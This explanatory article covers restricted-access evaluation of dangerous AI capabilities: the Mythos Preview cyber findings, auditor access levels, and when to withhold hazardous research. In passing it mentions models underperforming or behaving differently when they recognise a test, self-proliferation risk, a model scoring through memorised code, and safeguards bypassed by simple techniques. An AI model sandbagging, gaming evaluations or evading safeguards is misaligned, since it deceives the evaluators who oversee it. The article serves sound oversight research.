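# Sealed review and quarantined study of dangerous AI capabilities

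## What sealed review and quarantined study are

Some AI capabilities need to be examined even though describing them in full would be dangerous. Sealed review and quarantined study are ways of examining them under restricted conditions, without giving the public the model or the detailed findings. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is an example of a model with such capabilities. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack overnight and had a working one in the morning. The company had not trained the model specifically for this;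 the skill came with general improvement in coding and reasoning.

Anthropic had to learn what its model could do before deciding what to do with it. Its researchers put each target program in a container with no connection to the internet or other systems, and had the model search the program for security flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it found had no fix yet, so a full report would have helped attackers exploit them. Carlini and colleagues withheld the details, conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the withheld documents. Readers can later use the hashes to check that the documents existed in April and haven't been altered since.

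An outside check came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, a job that AISI reckons would take a human about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model paid no price for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether it could break into a well-defended system. (Those simulations have since lost much of their bite: a newer version of Mythos cleared all of them, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.)

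Sceptics thought the alarm overdone. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* recounts that some pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without catastrophe. That is a fair point about the size of the leap, but maintainers still had to fix the flaws in their software, whichever model found them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out an arrangement to help them. Eleven launch partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

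### The basic terms

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses *model* to mean a trained neural network, including its architecture and weights. The *weights* are the numbers the network learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) explains that if a developer publishes everything, a competent user can remove any built-in protection, and the developer can never recall the copies. A *system* is the model together with its interface, its filters and the rest of the product around it. A test of the system may reveal little about the model underneath.

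A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could enable large-scale harm, such as attacking networks or helping to make a biological weapon. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, political strategy and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep copies of itself running elsewhere. The paper defines "extreme" as damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also distinguishes capability from propensity. The two need different tests because a model may be able to plan an attack but have no tendency to do so unasked.

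*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses harmful requests, and others are separate classifiers that block certain questions or answers. Safeguards make capabilities harder to measure. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the tester still does not know what it could have answered, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusal away. Testers therefore want a *helpful-only model*, a version without the refusal training. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for this version alongside the one meant for release, and for the ability to switch the other safeguards on and off. Developers hesitate to grant this access because it could be misused. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous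 Capability Evaluations*, note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

A model's first answers do not show its full ability, even when it is not deliberately underperforming. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring that ability out through better prompts, further training on the task (fine-tuning), or scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. It is hard to know in advance how much elicitation will improve performance. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better. AISI uses all of these methods but acknowledges that it is still far from the performance a well-motivated attacker might reach. Weak elicitation produces false negatives, in which the test misses a dangerous capability that the model has. Testers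 can also overestimate a capability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps two separate sets of tasks.

### What the two labels mean

In a *sealed review*, admitted people examine a hazardous model, or the records about it, under terms that limit what they may take out or publish. In a *quarantined study*, researchers experiment on the dangerous capability itself in an isolated environment, and keep the hazardous outputs and any altered versions of the model inside it. An inspector who reads a developer's internal test results in a guarded room performs a sealed review but runs no experiment. Anthropic's researchers ran a quarantined study when they worked with the model in their isolated containers, and they didn't need an outside reviewer to do it. A state institute that tests an unreleased model usually does both. AISI divides its staff into named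 groups that see only what their role requires, and uses code names for each company and testing exercise.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues identified four kinds of hazardous material that have to be contained. The first is the bare results, because learning that something is possible can do damage. They recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built. The second is test questions about a dangerous skill, which someone else can use as training data for it. The third is elicitation techniques, which may take experts weeks to find and will often work on other, similar models. The fourth is the model that the experiment produces. Here Shevlane and colleagues distinguish routine fine-tuning by known methods from work that would count as a research contribution. They compare the latter to gain-of-function research in virology, where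 scientists give a pathogen new abilities in order to study them, and suggest that it may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. Running the experiment also carries risk, since a badly managed test of whether a model can self-proliferate could end with the model doing so.

"Sealed review" and "quarantined study" are descriptive labels, and a reader who searches the literature for them will find little. The established terms overlap with them without matching them:

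- *Structured access* comes from Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, and means a controlled interaction that lets somebody use an AI system while preventing both harmful use and unauthorised modification or copying. It covers ordinary customers as well as reviewers.
- *Secure third-party access* is the phrase of Hurel and colleagues, who wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with Google's support. They mean access for evaluation companies and independent researchers, and leave government regulators out.
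- *Managed access* is current in biosecurity. Carter and Butchello define it as allowing only validated users to reach the tools that add to biosecurity risk.
- *Trusted access* is a developer's term. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a framework that relies on identity and trust to put stronger cyber capabilities in the right hands.

### What they are not

Sealed review withholds material from the public but lets some outsiders examine it, and selected facts can be released. Under plain secrecy, only the developer sees the model and the findings, and everyone else has to take its word. Shevlane thought blanket secrecy usually unnecessary, because some information about a model is very useful to society but of little use to someone who wants to copy it. The literature's standard example of selective disclosure is the sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives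 without revealing anything else about the contents.

In a staged release, the public also gets the model, but later or in instalments. The usual example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, starting with smaller versions because it believed they were less open to misuse. Shevlane does not count this as structured access, because the smaller models were worse at nearly everything, including harmless uses, and OpenAI had no control over what people did with them once they were released. He argues more broadly that withholding part of the information works for facts but not for know-how. A government can disclose how many warheads it has without disclosing where they are, but there is no point at which a software user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive.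 They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full system.

Ordinary red-teaming of a public product, in which testers act as attackers against a model that anyone can buy, is not sealed and is usually less thorough than sealed review. Charnock and colleagues explain that the product's guardrails hide the full extent of the model's abilities, and that query limits can leave testers with too few results for a statistically meaningful answer. This testing also comes late, because any dangerous capability it finds has been available to the public since release.

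### Three purposes

One reason to examine a model's dangerous capabilities is to decide whether to continue a training run, whether to release the model, or how heavily to guard its weights. Shevlane and colleagues based their case for evaluation on such decisions, and held that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause training. Decision-makers need a good estimate of the most the model can do, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake. This is the argument for testing helpful-only models, trying hard to elicit their capabilities, and giving evaluators enough time.

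An audit checks a claim the developer has already made, such as that a model falls short of a danger threshold or that its safeguards hold. The auditor's main asset is independence. The auditor needs more than access to the model, because the claim rests on the developer's own tests and the auditor has to see how the developer ran them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of whether the company tested a fine-tuned variant or only the standard model, and warn that a developer who controls the evidence can pick out its best runs. Some auditors now work inside the company as embedded evaluators. AISI lists checking company claims among the main functions of outside testers, though it considered the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

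Defenders want to use the capability. A team that maintains a web browser needs the model to find the browser's vulnerabilities more than it needs to know the model's highest possible score on a standard test. The team can work through an interface while the developer keeps the weights. The results have to be released, however, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* accordingly announced a gradual shift in support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

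| Purpose | Who needs to be inside | What they need | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a decision | Developer's evaluators, state testers, specialists in the hazard | Helpful-only model, safeguards off, fine-tuning, weeks of work | An estimate of what the model can do, for the people who decide |
| Audit of a claim | Assessors with no stake in the developer | The model meant for release, plus internal results, methods and details of safeguards | A judgement on the claim, with as much reasoning as the terms allow |
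| Defence | Software maintainers, security teams, biosecurity researchers | Use of the capability through a monitored interface | Patches, detection tools and other countermeasures |

Approval for one purpose is therefore a weak reason to grant access for another. For example, a bank's security team in a trusted access programme does not need the developer's confidential test records, and an auditor who has read those records may never need to run an attack.

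### Where the practice comes from

These practices predate AI. Virologists work on dangerous pathogens in high-containment laboratories, and governments have long restricted weapons research to cleared staff. Milder versions are routine in the life sciences. Carter and Butchello cite human genome data, which users generally have to meet stringent criteria to access, and GISAID, a database of influenza genomes that requires registration with an institutional email address. Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, and Shevlane drew this comparison in 2022 when he applied the idea to AI.

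The debate at that time, known as "publication norms", was about which research outputs a developer should share and which it should conceal. Shevlane proposed asking how to structure access instead. People can copy a model's weights if they have them, but a developer can run the model on its own servers and let others use it without giving them the weights. This requires two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may do what with the system, and *modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting around those limits by altering the model or building another. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface, partly for commercial reasons. He also suggested that outside researchers might study a private model's inner workings without receiving a copy of it, which is close to what sealed review now means.

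He expected the objection that this concentrates power in the hands of developers, and gave two answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. The second is that open release spreads less power than its advocates suppose, because it lets each person use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. He adds that the weak do not always gain most from a tool that everyone can have, since handcuffs, for example, mainly help the police. The second answer is a good reply to people who equate openness with democracy, but it does not help someone who simply distrusts the company that holds the model. Only the first answer addresses that distrust, and it depends on an outside body having the skill and standing to examine the model.

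The 2023 paper on extreme risks, written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit groups, called for three sources of evaluation: the developer's own tests, access for external researchers, and audits by independent parties. It described external evaluation as under-developed, although ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The paper also warned that too much faith in evaluation results could lead a company to deploy a risky model.

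Government testers followed within months. AISI dates its work from November 2023, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models before release and set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused the center's mandate on national security, and its evaluations now include searching for vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

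## When is it right to study a danger and withhold the details?

Government testers and AI developers keep much of what they learn about dangerous capabilities to themselves. Scientists and security researchers normally publish so that others can check their work and build on it, so withholding results needs a justification. That justification starts from the idea that true information can do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an *information hazard* as the risk that spreading true information, or the prospect of its spreading, will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. He catalogued these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowing, so an information hazard in his sense may still be worth publishing.

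Some of his categories help decide what to seal. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* arises when the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. An *attention hazard* can come from material that is already public, because public worry about one way of doing harm narrows an adversary's search among many.

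A seal works well on data, but it can do little about an idea that somebody has already announced. It can also make an attention hazard worse, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

### The argument in four premises

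The case for studying a dangerous capability under seal runs as follows:

1. The study yields knowledge that defenders need.
2. The details would help attackers more than they would help defenders.
3. The seal holds long enough to matter.
4. The people inside will turn the knowledge into protection.

If all of this is true, it is right to do the study and withhold the details. Running the study is justified only if people will put the knowledge to use, and withholding the details is justified only if they favour the attacker and the seal will last. A researcher who stumbles on a dangerous result only has to decide whether to withhold the details.

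Running the study creates risk even with good security. Bostrom points out that an enemy can steal or copy the results of military research, so a country may end up fighting against its own inventions. A study whose results nobody uses adds to dangerous knowledge without any benefit.

### Is the danger real?

A critic may object that if a capability is weaker than its discoverers believe, defenders gain little from the study, and the seal hides the evidence of that weakness. Mythos Preview drew this criticism, and Epoch AI's review of the public evidence partly supports it. The review distinguishes finding a flaw from building an *exploit*, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. The jump in building exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, and the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend,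 with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people who saw no difference from GPT-5.5 had been looking at scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws is thinner. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

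Nobody knows the size of a danger before studying it. It makes sense to withhold the details while the estimate is uncertain, because a researcher who waits can still publish later, and publication can't be undone. This is a good reason to seal the details provisionally, but not to keep them sealed once the danger is estimated to be low. For Mythos, the public evidence supports sealing the exploits, but it gives much less support to secrecy about how well the model finds flaws.

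### Do the details help attackers more?

Openness has a good record in software. Outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss, and they write fixes that insiders have no time for. Any list of admitted organisations, including Project Glasswing's, leaves out most of the people who maintain the world's code. Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

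Recent measurements support Papadatos, at least for exploits. An attacker can see from a security patch where the flaw was, but working back from the patch to an attack used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built 8 working exploits on its own. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code, it built 8 complete attacks that turned an ordinary user's privileges into full control of the machine. A cheaper and less restricted model can do some of this too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, worked from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and produced one-click exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

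If the fix alone gives that much away, a full description of an unfixed flaw would give away more. But a study produces more than exploits. Test methods, error rates and the reasoning behind a risk estimate are less useful to an attacker, and outsiders are good at finding mistakes in them. The objection therefore applies to only some of the material, and a reviewer has to judge each item separately. The answer also varies by field, because a software maintainer can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, while no comparable fix exists for a new pathogen.

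### How long does the seal last?

Software security researchers have long withheld the details of a flaw for a limited time. They report it to the vendor, which gets up to 90 days to ship a patch before they go public. The security expert Himanshu Anand, cited in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, complains that this custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that the finder is probably the only person who has spotted the flaw. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the same view of whole models, arguing that it was too late to restrict the capability to trusted groups because freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier.

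Measurements of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, show that "closed" is too strong. The developer cannot control the downloaded copies, so it is reasonable to assume that attackers have a capability by the time an open-weight model has it. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test was lenient, because the open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations of Epoch AI's capability index on resampled benchmark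 scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. Four months may also be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found the same match in its own tests. The upper figure comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released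 almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warned that it could not predict from the result whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had just made.

When Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, about five months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Barry was less impressed, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* judged GLM-5.3 to be 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier.

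Other results vary widely. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test, while top American models averaged 76.2%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a security company's November test on web applications with planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, which matched or beat all five of the closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. That test ran each model inside one firm's four-agent attack system, so it is a narrow basis for a general claim.

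Scores can also overstate a model's ability. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. An examination of the successful runs found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to roughly 80% of them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes the study, in which the model also completed 3 of 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once.

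Four months is a fair low-end estimate for building attacks, and seven months is about as well supported. AISI states that its result covers only cyber capabilities, so applying the four-month figure to biology would be a guess.

### A worked example

Suppose a study finds a class of software flaws, and defenders working under seal need 6 months to fix them. Attackers independently reach the same capability after 4 months. They can then use the flaws until the fixes are finished, so the exposure lasts 2 months. This example is illustrative, and only the 4-month figure is based on measurements.

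Now suppose the researchers publish everything on the first day. More people work on the fix, but attackers can start at once, so the exposure lasts as long as the fix takes. Withholding the details is better if publishing cuts the time needed for a fix to 3 months, but publishing is better if it cuts that time to 1.5 months.

In general, let S be the time to a fix under seal, P the time to a fix after publication, and A the time attackers need on their own. The exposure is S − A under seal, or zero if A is larger than S, and P after publication. Immediate publication is better only if P is smaller than S − A. In the example that threshold is 2 months, so publication has to make work on the fix more than three times as fast.

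| Attackers arrive after (A) | Fix under seal (S) | Fix if published (P) | Exposure under seal | Exposure if published | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | 3 months | Seal |
| 4 months | 6 months | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1.5 months | Publish |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.5 months | None | 1.5 months | Seal |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | Publish |

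Whether early publication is justified depends heavily on how far attackers lag behind defenders. If the lag is 7 months, the top of AISI's range, defenders finish their work before attackers catch up, so no speed-up from openness justifies publishing early. If the lag is 2 months, publishing early is justified even if openness makes the work only one and a half times as fast.

Defenders could also combine the two policies by working under seal for 4 months, which completes two-thirds of the job, and publishing when attackers catch up. If openness doubles the pace, the last third takes 1 month instead of 2, so the exposure lasts 1 month. That is shorter than under either a permanent seal or immediate publication. In this simple model, the combined policy always beats both if attackers arrive before the sealed fix is ready and openness speeds up the work at all. This supports setting the seal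 to expire close to when attackers are expected to catch up.

In real cases, attackers do not all gain the capability at the same time. A well-funded state may have it in the first month, while a small gang may still need the published details in the fifth. Harm per month also varies, and wide publication probably increases it because more people can attack. The Firefox experiments suggest that secrecy ends on the day the patch ships, so the "none" in the table is optimistic unless users install the patch almost at once. The basic comparison still holds, but these complications mean that a developer who claims to need secrecy should be able to estimate how long the fix will take and how far behind the attackers are.

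### Whose interests does the seal serve?

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Bostrom distinguishes an *enemy hazard*, in which information strengthens somebody who threatens us, from a *competitiveness hazard*, in which it strengthens a rival. Trade secrets fall into the second category. The same information can pose both hazards, and an outsider who cannot see it cannot tell which one led the developer to withhold it. Epoch AI lists safety, commercial and competitive reasons together when it explains why leading labs hold back models. A developer mainly interested in its lead over rivals has little reason to release protections quickly, and it gains useful publicity from a reputation for having built something too dangerous to sell.

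Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3 shows how hard it is to separate the motives. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The finding is useful, but it comes from a company that sells access to a closed model and is writing about an open competitor.

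A danger can be real even when the people describing it have a commercial motive, and the people who know a model best will nearly always have a stake in it. Because of that motive, they should have to show evidence that their work behind the seal produces protection, rather than just promise that it will. Outsiders can see patches that reach users. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with discovering more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which is evidence that insiders used their head start, although finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. It would also help if the seal had an end date and if some of the people inside gained nothing from the developer's success.

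### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to seal finished research concerned bird flu. H5N1 influenza had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. By 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health authorities should watch for. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group sent theirs to *Nature*.

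In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. People with a legitimate need would receive the full versions. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, most participants preferred full publication after a delay, partly because nobody could quickly settle who should receive the withheld parts and on what terms.

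At the end of March the board examined revised manuscripts and reversed itself, backing full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It reasoned that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse and that knowledge of the mutations might improve surveillance. The journals had published both papers by the end of June 2012, after withholding the details for some months.

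Peter Palese, a virologist who had helped reconstruct the 1918 pandemic virus, opposed the redaction. He argued that publishing that earlier work openly had drawn in other researchers, who found that existing vaccines and drugs worked against the virus. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did. Thomas Inglesby and colleagues, biosecurity specialists in Baltimore, thought the experiments should not have gone ahead because an escape from the laboratory could be catastrophic, a risk that withholding a paper does not reduce.

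Judged by the four premises, the case for sealing was weak even before the board voted. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so the idea was already public, and the fight over redaction then made two specialist papers world news, much as Bostrom's remarks on clumsy suppression would predict. The size of the danger was also unclear. Early accounts suggested that the virus was both airborne and deadly, but Fouchier later explained that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died of it. Board members disagreed in good faith about whether the details favoured attackers, as their split vote shows. The clearest failure was on the last premise, because no system existed for getting the sealed details to the vaccine developers and surveillance teams who were supposed to use them. Redaction would therefore have withheld the knowledge from defenders too.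 A government that wants the option of sealing research has to build a system for sharing the details with defenders before a dangerous result appears.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Ten years later a small group of researchers made the decision for themselves. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina. The company had a model that proposed new drug molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on the misuse of new technology, and to prepare, the researchers set the model to favor toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, on an in-house server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set, none of which they synthesized. The molecules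 included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

They published the finding that this was possible and an outline of their method, but withheld the molecules. In Bostrom's terms, they released the idea and kept back the data. Some critics said the alarm was overdone because nobody had tested the predicted toxicity, a chemist would still have to find a way to make the substance, and states that want nerve agents already have recipes for lethal ones. Others worried about the publication itself, since a widely reported article tells people who had never thought of it that drug-discovery software can also be used to design poisons. These criticisms weaken each other, because the less useful a list of predicted poisons is to an attacker, the less harm there is in drawing attention to it.

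Withholding the molecules still looks right, because a ranked list of poisons might help an attacker and a chemist who designs medicines does not need one. Most of the other arguments for sealing do not apply here. The secrecy could not last, since the researchers had used widely available methods and data, and they acknowledged that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. They also did not report any antidote or detector that came out of the list. The protective value lay in the warning, which they published. They suggested that developers could offer the models themselves through a controlled interface with a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

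## How much access a reviewer needs

Reviewers need deeper access to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability than to show that it has one. One working attack is enough to show that the model can produce it. A failed attempt shows much less, because the reviewer may have used weak prompts, tested a version that refuses, or made too few attempts, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. People outside a sealed review often see only the verdict, so they cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the reviewer failed to elicit it.

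### What 300 failures show

Suppose a reviewer gives a model a dangerous task n times and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

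After 300 failures, the success rate could still be 1%. An attacker who can make 500 attempts at that rate has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. Low bounds are much harder to reach for long tasks. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated corporate network, and if all ten had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would still have been about 26% by the exact calculation.

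The attempts also have to be independent, which they often aren't. Thirty tasks with ten attempts each give less information than 300 separate tasks, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The bound applies only to the elicitation method the reviewer used. A model that fails on 300 plain prompts might still succeed with better tools or a little extra training.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early argument against relying on a model's outputs alone. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model studied this way, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Running more queries doesn't solve this, so the reviewer needs other methods, most of which require more access.

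### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the reviewer can do with the model, what the developer tells the reviewer about it, and how long the reviewer has. They describe access to the model with three terms from software testing. With *black-box* access the reviewer sees only outputs, with *grey-box* access the reviewer can see or change some of the internals, and with *white-box* access the reviewer can see and change all of them. They combine the three dimensions into access levels AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

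| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, to its helpful-only version and to versions saved during training; its written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Dangerous topics in the training data; standing instructions and tools; the developer's assertions about its own tests; how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
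| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the reviewer's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities behind those words, and the filters' responses | Also detailed test methods, tool configurations and run-time settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also full view and control of the internals, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the filters themselves | Also full internal reports and transcripts, the make-up of the training data, and the design of the scaffolding | More than 20 business days |

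At AL1 a reviewer can test a model before release. The helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning can help the reviewer tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused. This access adds a risk, because outsiders operate a model without its usual protections. OpenAI has reported an incident involving access to the public internet that occurred while AISI was testing OpenAI's models with the cyber filters off to measure their underlying capability.

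AL2 partly avoids the 3/n problem. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and then picking one. A reviewer who can see these probabilities can directly determine how likely a short answer is, while a black-box reviewer has to ask a question thousands of times to find an answer that comes up once in a thousand. Seeing the probabilities helps less with a long hacking task, where success depends on many steps and on how the target responds.

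Fine-tuning is the larger gain at AL2, because training the model on the task gives the reviewer a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of its ability. The risks are also greater, because token probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design, and the reviewer's training data and methods for defeating safeguards would help an attacker if they leaked.

A reviewer with AL3 can examine *activations*, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. The reviewer can use them to train a *probe*, a small classifier that looks for signs that the model is representing a particular idea, such as deception. The reviewer can also alter the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes, and can attack the safety filters separately from the model. The same access might let a malicious reviewer reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Another risk is that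 full transcripts of internal tests can contain details about pathogens.

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the case for AL3 is based mainly on work with open models. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

Researchers define grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. A report that describes access only as "grey-box" may therefore leave unclear whether the reviewer could fine-tune the model, which is what a reader most needs to know.

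Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments linked to the AI Act that developers can sign. The Code asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. In their reading, AL1 is the minimum and corresponds to the Code's "best practice", AL2 corresponds to its "state of the art", and AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" methods.

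*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) may require more than the minimum. Its signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For the reasons above, a black-box test that found nothing can hardly do that. If the matching is right, AL2 should be the usual level for a model that might be dangerous.

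### What the developer has to tell

Information about the model helps a reviewer interpret its failure on a test. If the developer kept most texts on a dangerous topic out of the training data, a low score on that topic is easier to believe. If the developer's scaffolding is better than the reviewer's, the reviewer's score may be too low. The developer's internal results show whether its staff reached a different answer, and how.

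Developers can share very different amounts of their own test results with a reviewer. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. If accurate, the statement ruled out a direct disagreement, but it did not show whether both sides had tested too weakly. A reviewer needs the developer's methods and, ideally, the transcripts to judge that.

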